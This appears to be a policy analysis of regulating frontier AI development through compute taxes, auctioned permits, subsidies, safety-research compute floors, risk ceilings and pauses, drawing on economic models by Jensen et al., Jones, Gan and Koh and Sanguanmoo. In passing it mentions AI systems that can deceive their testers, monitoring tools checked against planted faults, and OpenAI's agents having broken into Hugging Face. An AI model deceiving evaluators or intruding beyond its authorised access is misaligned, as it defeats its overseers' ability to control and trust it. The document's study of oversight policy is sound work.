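A direct safety standard creates no permits to hoard, but its fixed costs can still keep competitors out. Scott Alexander's $25 million allowance for testing would be 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion model but 25% of the cost of a $100 million one. A lab buying permits at auction pays in proportion to the compute it uses, which is easier on a small newcomer. Standards can reduce the burden of fixed costs by exempting smaller firms from the heaviest duties, as New York's RAISE Act does.

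Incumbents also gain if they help write the standard. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could favour methods they already use. Even a neutral rule may be easier for an established lab to meet if assessors rely on safety records, which new companies lack.

If each company has its own risk ceiling, the combined risk rises as more companies enter. With three companies already at a ceiling of 1% a month, a fourth would raise the combined risk over 18 months from about 42% to about 52%. To keep the total at 42%, a regulator would have to tighten every company's ceiling or refuse to admit the newcomer, and the existing labs would have a strong interest in keeping the newcomer out.

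## Whether dearer compute makes labs spend more or less on safety

A compute tax or a permit price raises the cost of safety research along with everything else a lab does with its chips. Safety researchers need compute to train test models, examine finished ones and, increasingly, run AI agents that do the research themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents worked on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Doubling the price would not have stopped that experiment. But a lab short of chips may find safety work easiest to postpone, because serving customers brings in revenue and slowing other research could let rivals get ahead.

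However, a lab with less compute builds weaker models, which may need less work to make safe. Whether a cap raises or lowers risk depends on which effect is larger.

### When a higher price lowers the risk

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model several labs racing to develop a powerful AI system. Each lab buys compute at the market price and divides it between performance and safety, as follows:

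performance = *B* × (capability compute)^β

odds of no disaster = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a better system safe. A 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of safety by about θ%. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of all the labs' combined performance. The winner collects a prize if no lab causes a disaster, and every lab takes a loss if one does. Each lab chooses the amounts of compute for safety and performance that suit it best, given what the others choose.

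When the labs are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (This is the condition in the paper's formal claim and abstract, but the introduction has it reversed.) For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab halves both its safety compute and its capability compute. Having less safety compute multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 0.71. Its lower performance multiplies those odds by 1.19 if θ is 0.5, which leaves the lab less safe overall, or by 1.68 if θ is 1.5, which leaves it safer.

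Labs also change how they divide their compute when the price changes. Suppose there are two identical labs, and a disaster would cost each of them as much as winning is worth. If *A* is set so that the chance of disaster is 9.8% at the original price, solving the model gives:

| | Chance of disaster, θ = 0.5 | Safety share of compute | Chance of disaster, θ = 1.5 | Safety share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
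| Original price | 9.8% | 26% | 9.8% | 35% |
| All compute costs twice as much | 10.9% | 29% | 9.0% | 32% |
| Only capability compute costs twice as much | 8.8% | 38% | 7.6% | 42% |

Doubling the price of all compute makes the labs buy about half as much, but changes the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. The share of compute they devote to safety rises when they become less safe and falls when they become safer, because a safer lab gains less from further safety work. If that share rose after a tax, a government could not conclude that the tax had reduced the risk.

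Doubling only the price of capability compute lowers the risk in both cases. A tax that exempted safety research would have this effect, but only if labs could not pass off capability research as safety research.

Nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew, which suggests that safety might keep up with performance. But that finding concerned chatbots, so it is weak evidence about systems that can deceive their testers, and θ could be much higher for those systems.

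Compute is also the model's only input, so labs can't respond to a higher price by hiring more safety researchers. Each lab chooses only once, so the model omits the main benefit that supporters of a cap expect, which is that slower progress gives people more time to learn. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many parameter values instead of proving them. Their plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone isn't "an especially promising way to improve safety".

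### Helping the careful lab

If raising the price for everyone does little, a government could instead make compute cheaper for the lab it trusts most. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single lab makes disaster as unlikely as the government wishes. The other labs can no longer compete, so the subsidised lab no longer has to worry about performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety. This assumes the lab wants better performance only to beat its rivals. A lab that also valued advanced AI for its own sake would keep trying to improve performance.

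Smaller subsidies can reduce overall safety. If a careful lab gets a modest subsidy, its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up, and the careful lab's extra safety work may not make up for this. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, the careful lab is less tempted to cut corners in response. It is therefore sometimes safer to subsidize the less careful lab.

Which lab it is better to subsidise depends largely on why one is more careful than the other. Suppose one lab thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is easy. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the two disagree strongly enough, subsidising the first lab is better. When their beliefs are closer, or when any lab can cause a disaster, subsidising either one could be better. If the careful lab differs only in expecting to lose more from a disaster, subsidising its rival is better for many parameter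 values.

The same three researchers looked at more targeted measures in a follow-up paper, which *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises. A subsidy that labs can spend only on safety research works better than a general compute subsidy. For the same money, subsidising labs that meet a safety threshold or penalising labs that miss it can work much better still.

A restricted grant is weaker than a threshold partly because a lab can move its own compute away from safety. Suppose a lab plans to use 10 units for safety and receives another 8 that it may use only for safety. It can move 8 of its own units to capability research and still use 10 for safety. A threshold prevents this because the lab has to reach the required level of safety whoever pays for the compute.

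Under the threshold scheme, an auditor judges how safe a lab will be after it receives the subsidy, not how safe it was before. This distinction also matters for Christoph's risk-weighted permits, which make compute cheaper for labs with strong safeguards. If evaluators rarely updated the weights, a lab could earn a low weight and then use the cheaper compute to race. In a race that every lab would prefer to run more slowly, a lab may also welcome a heavy penalty if it keeps rivals from cutting corners.

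### A compute tax that pays for safety research

The government could also spend the revenue from a tax on the safety research that labs neglect. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much such research might be worth. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it could be justified. Jones calculates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

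These figures depend on the spending being effective. If it removed only a fifth of that 1% risk, the same reasoning would support spending about 1% of GDP a year. Jones's full model accounts for this, and in most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP is still worthwhile, even without counting future generations. But Quality Digest reports that in about a third of the scenarios the best amount to spend is nothing, because the risk is negligible or the spending would do no good.

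Jones's figure of one per cent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so the figure is seven or eight times Anthropic's annual spending at that rate. It measures what safety would be worth to the public if money could buy it, but safety researchers could not usefully spend $300 billion next year.

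Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund safety research. He raised the idea again in a Stanford GSB article (2026), without working out a rate or a design. By making GPUs more expensive, the tax could raise or lower the risk, as Jensen and colleagues found, but the safety research it funded should lower it. A government that auctioned compute permits could spend the proceeds the same way.

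### Taking safety compute from customers or from capability research

If total compute is fixed, any increase for safety research must come from another use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the losses from taking it from customers with those from taking it from capability research. The paper is an unrefereed preprint, and its risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumes that 50% of compute initially goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

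As in Gan's other simulations, the lab needs 18 months at full speed to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A regulator wants to lower that chance as far as possible, but it must not deprive customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise get in those 18 months, or about two months' worth. It also must not delay any advance in capability by more than a year.

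Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get now but delays nothing. If the lab takes it from capability research instead, current services are unaffected and safety researchers have more time before each advance, so each unit moved cuts the danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But better models arrive later, and so does the day when capability research ends and the lab can give those chips to customers.

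| | From customers | From research, if customers get 95% of compute afterwards | From research, if customers stay at 45% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for each percentage point of compute moved | None | 0.11 months | 0.11 months |
| Services lost per unit moved (Gan's index) | 39 | 66 | 37 |
| Danger removed per unit of services lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

When customers' share of compute after completion is above 63.5%, taking extra safety compute from customers causes a smaller loss than taking it from capability research, because diverting research compute would delay completion and keep customers waiting for a large expansion in services. Below 63.5%, taking it from capability research causes the smaller loss, and at exactly 63.5% the two losses are equal.

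If all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers at a constant rate, customers keep 35% of the total and safety research gets almost 15%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 58%. The best schedule Gan found lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers. That schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. Taking compute early harms customers less, because models are still weak and there are fewer chips to serve customers with, and what researchers learn early makes all later development safer. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

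Allowing the regulator to slow capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point, but only because the regulator's budget is small. Each further unit taken from customers harms them more. Once the regulator may take more than about 30% of customers' services, taking from capability research does less harm, even if customers get 95% of compute afterwards.

Where extra safety compute should come from also depends on how much of its compute the lab uses for research. Gan finds that if the share is above 64%, the extra should come from capability research at the original budget too, regardless of how much compute customers get later. Removing one percentage point from a large research programme slows it only slightly. Gan's formula gives a delay of about 0.08 months at a 73% share, instead of 0.11. Customers have so little compute at that point that losing more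 would hurt them a lot.

Anthropic seems to be in this position. Gan cites its registration statement for selling shares to the public, which shows that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The rest went mainly to research. Anthropic also reports that demand has exceeded its capacity, so it could have sold more to customers. Gan infers that Anthropic values research compute above the revenue it gives up, partly to stay ahead of rivals, and that a regulator who also took the danger into account would trim research first.

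The evidence for the flip is not strong. The 73% includes free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below the 64% threshold. Anthropic's figure for 2025 was at least 62%, a minimum just under that threshold, and Gan cites estimates for OpenAI of about three-quarters in 2024 and half in 2025. The answer also depends on how quickly the value of extra services to customers falls, which Gan assumed rather than measured. If it falls faster than assumed, research should be worthwhile even in the original case, and if it falls more slowly, serving customers should be worthwhile even when they get no extra compute afterwards.

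### What labs spend now, and who decides under a cap

Anthropic has published the most specific figure for safety spending. According to Gan, it estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, based on staff's best-effort labels for one week in 2026. If research takes 73% of its compute, safety gets about 4% of the total, close to the 5% that Gan assumes. At Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate, safety's share would be a little over $400 million a quarter. If Anthropic didn't cut back, a 10% tax on all its compute would raise about $1 billion a quarter, more than twice that amount.

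Other figures are harder to use, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI under control. The pledge covered a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the total grew. If the total had tripled each year, as Epoch AI finds OpenAI's compute spending now does, the entire pledge would have equalled less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

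The LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* estimates safety's share of labs' research by using an AI model to sort the titles of their publications by topic. Labs have good commercial reasons to publish safety work and keep capability work private, so such counts probably exaggerate how much compute labs spend on safety.

This spending is far below what some researchers have asked for. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project's floors would give 25% of all compute to safety research and 5% to capability research. Safety would then get five-sixths of research compute, compared with 6% at Anthropic.

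A total cap would not close this gap, because the lab would still decide how to divide its compute. Suppose a lab has 100 units, with 50 for capability research and 5 for safety as in Gan's example, and the government cuts the total to 80. If the lab reduced every use by a fifth, safety would get 4 units. A lab in a race might instead keep all 50 units for capability research and take the cut from customers and safety. A 25% floor for safety research would reserve 20 of the 80 units for it, four times as many as before the cut. A risk ceiling sets no share, but it makes a lab use as much compute for safety as it needs to stay below the limit. Gan points out that the White House Accord sets no compute aside for safety research.

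To enforce a floor, auditors would need better records than labs now keep. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and plans the total, not the amount for each type of work. Its 6% figure comes from labels that staff applied when the labels had no consequences. A floor would give labs a reason to label every borderline project as safety research.

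## Which rule does better when nobody knows how productive safety research is

A compute floor makes a lab use chips for safety research, but the research might not reduce risk much. As Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much a month of it lowers the chance of catastrophe. The government therefore has to write the rule before it knows how well the research works. If it works well, a short delay makes development much safer. If it works badly, a government that insists on low risk may hold up development for years, while one that allows only a fixed delay may gain little safety.

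### Weitzman's test for choosing a rule

A regulator who knew every cost and benefit could get the same result from a tax as from a cap. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which works better when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost. A tax fixes the price of the last unit but leaves the quantity uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. Both will usually be somewhat wrong, so the regulator should choose the one whose errors do less damage.

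For compute, let *c* be the rate at which the cost of giving up one more unit rises, and *h* the rate at which the harm from using one more unit rises. If σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost, the average advantage of a tax over a cap is

Δ = σ²(*c* − *h*) / 2*c*².

The tax is better when costs rise faster than harm, and the cap is better when harm rises faster.

The hypothetical lab from earlier uses 100 units of compute, and each further unit it gives up costs it 0.1 more than the last. Suppose that at 70 units, one more unit would do 3 of harm. The regulator expects a cut of 30 to be best, but the cost of giving up each unit is equally likely to be 1 higher or 1 lower than expected. Under a cap of 70, the lab cuts 30 units either way. Under a tax of 3 per unit, it cuts 20 if the cost is high and 40 if it is low.

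| Rise in harm with each further unit of compute | Average gain in welfare from the cap | Average gain from the tax | Advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 180 | 170 | −10 |

Letting the lab keep more compute when compute is unusually valuable makes sense if every unit does the same harm. But if each additional unit does much more harm than the last, the ten extra units the lab sometimes keeps do more damage than the flexibility is worth. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes would be inefficient, but offering a price for them might not bring enough.

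Uncertainty about the harm affects the comparison only if it is related to uncertainty about the cost. For AI the two are probably related, because a discovery that makes compute more valuable to a lab may also make it more dangerous. Suppose that in the first row of the table each unit does 4 of harm when the cost is high and 2 when it is low. The tax then lets the lab keep more compute when compute is most harmful, so the tax's advantage of 5 becomes a disadvantage of 5.

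The tax's disadvantage of 10 in the last row assumes a single lab. With three labs whose costs were independent, the disadvantage would shrink to zero, because some labs would cut more than expected and others less. But frontier labs use similar chips and methods, so a regulator that misjudged one lab's costs would probably misjudge the others' in the same direction.

### What compute shares and risk ceilings leave uncertain

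Gan applies similar reasoning to the main pacing proposals, though none of them is a tax. A rule on compute shares fixes when each level of capability arrives, because those dates depend on how much compute goes to capability research. How dangerous the models will be by then is uncertain, because it depends on what safety researchers have learned. Under a risk ceiling, a lab must wait until it can advance without exceeding the permitted risk, so the dates are uncertain instead.

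The choice therefore depends partly on whether too much delay or too much risk would do more harm. Each percentage point of catastrophe risk adds about the same expected loss, whether the total is 10% or 40%. The harm from delay might rise suddenly if a less careful rival took the lead after a year. By analogy with Weitzman's rule, that would favour fixing the dates. The argument for fixing them would be weaker if losing the lead mattered little, or if the harm from losing it grew only gradually.

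To compare the rules numerically, Gan's unrefereed preprint needs a figure for the productivity of safety research. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's guess that careful regulation could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this improvement as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate. For the pause to have that effect, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later risk. This "fitted productivity" rests on judgment, and Gan mostly uses the simulations to test what would happen if the true figure were higher or lower.

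They also separate state risk, which here builds up each month a model is in use, from transition risk, which depends on the size of the step to a stronger model. Suppose a model carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each month, and building its successor carries a further 3%. If the successor takes ten months, the total risk is about 5%. If it takes twenty, the total is about 7%, because the lab uses the old model for longer and still has to take the same step. Going slower is worthwhile only if safety research during the extra ten months reduces the total risk by more than 2 percentage points.

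### When safety research is weaker than expected

Gan sets each rule so that, at the fitted productivity, the longest delay it causes to any level of capability is 12 months. The compute floors leave 7.7% of compute for capability research and reserve 25% for safety. The risk ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Gan then lowers the productivity of safety research without changing the rules.

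| Productivity of safety research | Longest delay under compute floors | Chance of catastrophe under floors | Longest delay under the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half the fitted value | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter of the fitted value | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |
| Zero | 12 months | 80% | Development never finishes | — |

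In each row, the chance of catastrophe without a rule is 75%. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise it by 5.4 points, because they make labs spend longer with dangerous models for no extra protection. The floors still help at a quarter of the fitted productivity, so they increase the risk only if safety research achieves very little.

A lag on the models that labs may use for AI research does worse. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because most of the delay comes late in development, when each month is most dangerous. Gan uses a lag of 21 months to match the delay from the other rules, whereas the AI Futures Project suggests a lag of nine months.

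The ceiling can raise the total risk because it doesn't limit the number of months. At half the fitted productivity, labs may need 43 months to finish instead of 18. If they stayed at the ceiling throughout, the total risk would reach about 88%.

That result is less secure than the finding about delay. For each row, Gan adjusts the underlying danger to keep the risk without a rule at 75%. If the danger stays fixed, halving safety research's productivity raises the risk without a rule to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88%, but the delay grows to 33 months. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the ceiling barely changes the risk at half the fitted productivity, though it still causes a 26-month delay.

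### Ten assumptions about safety research

Gan also compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions, this time resetting each rule so that its longest delay is always one year. The table gives the fall in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. A minus sign means the chance rises.

| Assumption | Compute floors | Pause with extra safety research | Risk ceiling | Lag on research models |
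|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted case | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Productivity is a quarter as high | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 | −12.1 |
| Productivity is half as high | 34.7 | 35.0 | −20.8 | −6.4 |
| Productivity is 1.5 times as high | 68.1 | 65.5 | 60.1 | 20.3 |
| Productivity triples as models improve | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 | 18.9 |
| Half of early knowledge loses its value | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
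| Productivity rises with total safety compute | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 36.0 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 58.6 | 48.7 | −23.9 | 6.8 |
| A quarter of the danger comes after the final milestone | 60.3 | 54.3 | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| The final model stays just as dangerous until research makes it safer | 64.3 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

Compute floors lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, while the ceiling's effect ranges from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. The ceiling beats the floors in only two cases, by two or three points each time. In both cases, safety research becomes more productive during development, so a lab's later research is more useful.

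Moving compute from customers to safety research, while leaving capability research unchanged, also lowers the risk in all ten cases, by 7 to 44 points, and causes no delay.

The ceiling's poor results depend heavily on how the lab responds to it. In Gan's simulation of the fitted case, the lab changes nothing until its risk reaches the ceiling in about month 13. It then slows down and moves the freed compute to safety research, but it has already missed a year in which extra research could have protected every later model. The floors require that research from the start.

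A lab that planned ahead could do much better under the same ceiling. At the fitted productivity of safety research, one such plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 65% to 2% with the same one-year delay. The comparison is therefore better evidence for early safety research than for fixed compute shares. A ceiling could encourage early research if assessors checked both whether a lab was safe now and how it would keep its next few models under the limit.

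### Promising low risk and a short delay together

A government worried about rivals might want to guarantee both a risk ceiling and a deadline. In Gan's example, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The government can guarantee both only if it can rule out very low productivity in safety research.

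Without any safety research, the monthly risk from having the final model in use would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab puts all its compute into safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months for all of development. If productivity were less than 57% of the fitted value, the safety research alone would take longer than that, and no rule could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

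Gan shows that both are possible at 69% or more. The lab first puts all its compute into safety research for a year, without advancing capability. It then develops new models at its original pace, but a year behind its original schedule. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that previously took half of it needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

A government that can rule out more of the pessimistic cases can choose a cheaper version.

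| | Government must allow for 69% of fitted productivity | Government can rule out anything below the fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent only on safety research | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Customers' share of compute during development | None | 39% |
| Services lost over two years | All | 52% |
| Services lost over five years | 13% | 4.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity allowed for | 8% | 8% |

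Better evidence about safety research could cut the five-year cost by more than two-thirds. If the productivity of safety research is between 57% and 69% of the fitted value, Gan's results don't show whether both promises can be kept.

The five-year losses look small partly because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes near the end. At full speed, customers get almost 14 times as much value over five years as over the first two. If full-speed development takes 36 months, customers lose 43% of five-year services under the strict version instead of 13%, because they wait four years for any service. Under the cheaper version, they lose 6.1%.

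The plan also assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the lab does. A lab that served no customers for two and a half years would have little revenue to buy chips, so someone else would have to pay for them. And if half of what researchers learn on early models loses its value for later ones, the strict version requires safety research to be more productive than the fitted value.

The 57% and 69% limits stay the same when Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, 10% or 5%, because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion. At 25%, for example, the combined ceiling for the three companies falls from about 4.9% a month to about 1%.

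### Pauses and stockpiled compute

A pause can lower the risk even if researchers learn nothing from it. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of the period, when AI can already automate coding but isn't yet very dangerous. The lab keeps adding chips during the pause, so it resumes with four times as much compute and moves faster through the later stages, where each month is most dangerous.

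Gan measures this with cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over time. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. Waiting a year with the early model adds 0.028, and spending less time with the later models subtracts 0.201. The total falls to 1.213, which corresponds to a 70.3% chance, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. Because progress is faster after the pause, the final model arrives only about five months late.

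A later pause helps less because the lab spends the year with a more dangerous model. The gain disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8 of the original 18-month schedule. Starting in month 15 raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

But rushing after a pause could be dangerous. Gan assumes that the risk of moving to a stronger model depends only on the size of the step. If a lab moves twice as fast, this part of its monthly risk doubles but lasts half as long, so the total is unchanged. A hurried lab might, however, skip tests or miss warning signs. If doubling the speed made this part of the monthly risk four times as large, then under Gan's equations the early pause would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 2.6 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7.

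This is the usual worry about letting labs stockpile chips during a pause. The government could reduce the danger by limiting chip purchases or by making labs resume gradually, but a gradual return would lose the benefit of passing quickly through the most dangerous stages. Which effect matters more depends on how much haste adds to the risk, and Gan doesn't estimate that.

The benefit also depends on the danger ending once the lab has built the final model. If that model remains dangerous, reaching it sooner helps less, and what researchers learned during the pause matters more. This is why Gan's pause with extra safety research does far better. In the fitted case it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 54.8 percentage points, so most of its benefit comes from learning rather than from faster progress afterwards.

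### Limits that change as the government learns

A government can change its limit over time. Weitzman's choice between a tax and a cap matters because a regulator has to keep its decision in place for a while. If it could adjust either one as soon as it learned something, both could work equally well.

In the unrefereed preprint *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets the highest level a technology may reach at each date and changes that limit as it learns about the danger. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up the technology and cannot scale it back down. People can learn about the danger by scaling up, by waiting, or both. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about the harm.

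Suppose scaling up would benefit society by 10 a year if the technology is safe and harm it by 20 a year if it is dangerous, with a 40% chance of danger. Over two years, scaling up immediately has an expected value of −4. If a year of waiting would reveal whether the technology is safe, waiting and then scaling up only if it is safe has an expected value of 6. A company that counts only a quarter of the harm would expect 8 from scaling up immediately and 6 from waiting, so it would not wait. A speed limit would make it wait, then let it scale up if the technology proves safe.

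The regulator sets the limit at the path it would choose itself, given what it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives the best worst-case result, whatever else the company knows and however little it cares about harm, within their assumptions. If the company moves more slowly than the limit allows, it presumably has private reasons to fear the technology. Society has even more reason to welcome that restraint, because the company counts less of the harm than society does. The regulator therefore doesn't need to tax progress below the limit.

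They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that offers the same guarantee and that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. If labs expected the government to drop a limit, they would have a reason to wait it out. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, recommends adaptive quotas when the regulator learns as the technology develops. The newer paper adds learning from the passage of time.

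Researchers can also use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time and is less likely to do so at larger scales. But to set the limit, the regulator needs to know how likely this is, which is similar to the quantity Gan says nobody knows. Their guarantee covers surprises about the company but not the regulator's mistakes about how quickly safety research works.

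The limit would apply to the technology's level, which for AI might mean capability rather than compute. The model has only one company, so it doesn't show what to do if a rival keeps advancing the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be or how to enforce it. They suggested in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that AI might still be some distance from needing any such policy.

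### What to measure before choosing

The AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk ceiling to fixed compute shares, mainly because a ceiling would slow development late, when extra time is worth more. Gan's simulations support this only under some conditions. In the fitted case, a one-year pause with extra safety research works best at the very start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If early knowledge also loses half its value along the way, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the final risk by only three points more than pausing at the start.

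It would therefore be useful to measure whether safety methods developed on today's models still work on stronger ones. Researchers could apply last year's monitoring tools to this year's models and count how many planted faults the tools still catch. They could also compare a team's progress on the same safety problem with older and newer AI assistants. If old methods soon fail and newer assistants are much more productive, that strengthens the case for late safety research, and so for a ceiling.

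It would also help to know how much safety research advances capability. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute does so, the ceiling raises the risk by 23.9 points instead of lowering it by 10.5, while the effect of the floors barely changes. Labs could estimate this share by checking how often they use results from safety projects to train their main models. Outside auditors would have to repeat the check, since a lab would gain from reporting a low figure.

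Incident records could show whether danger comes mainly from using models or from building new ones. If serious incidents cluster around training runs and first use, slowing down adds little danger even when safety research is weak, but if they keep happening for as long as a model is in use, slowing down without learning anything is much riskier. The records would reveal little about catastrophes that have never happened, but using them would be better than assuming, as Gan does, that the two sources of danger are equal.

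Gan's model leaves out the other precautions that the AI Futures Project expects a ceiling to encourage, such as withdrawing a misbehaving model. This makes the ceiling look worse than it might be. But the model also favors the ceiling by assuming that assessors know the true risk at every moment.

The AI Futures Project's plan to start with simpler rules fits Gan's results fairly well, because floors would start safety research early, while the government learned how well it worked. Gan also finds that a fixed split of 50% of compute for safety research, 42% for customers and 8% for capability research lowers the risk in all ten cases with a delay of less than a year. Customers lose at most 5.2% of services over five years, but up to 45% over the first two. The split keeps the three companies' combined monthly risk below a ceiling throughout development, but that ceiling is about ten times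 as high as the one in the main scenario. The government would need evidence that safety research is productive enough to meet a much stricter ceiling before promising one.
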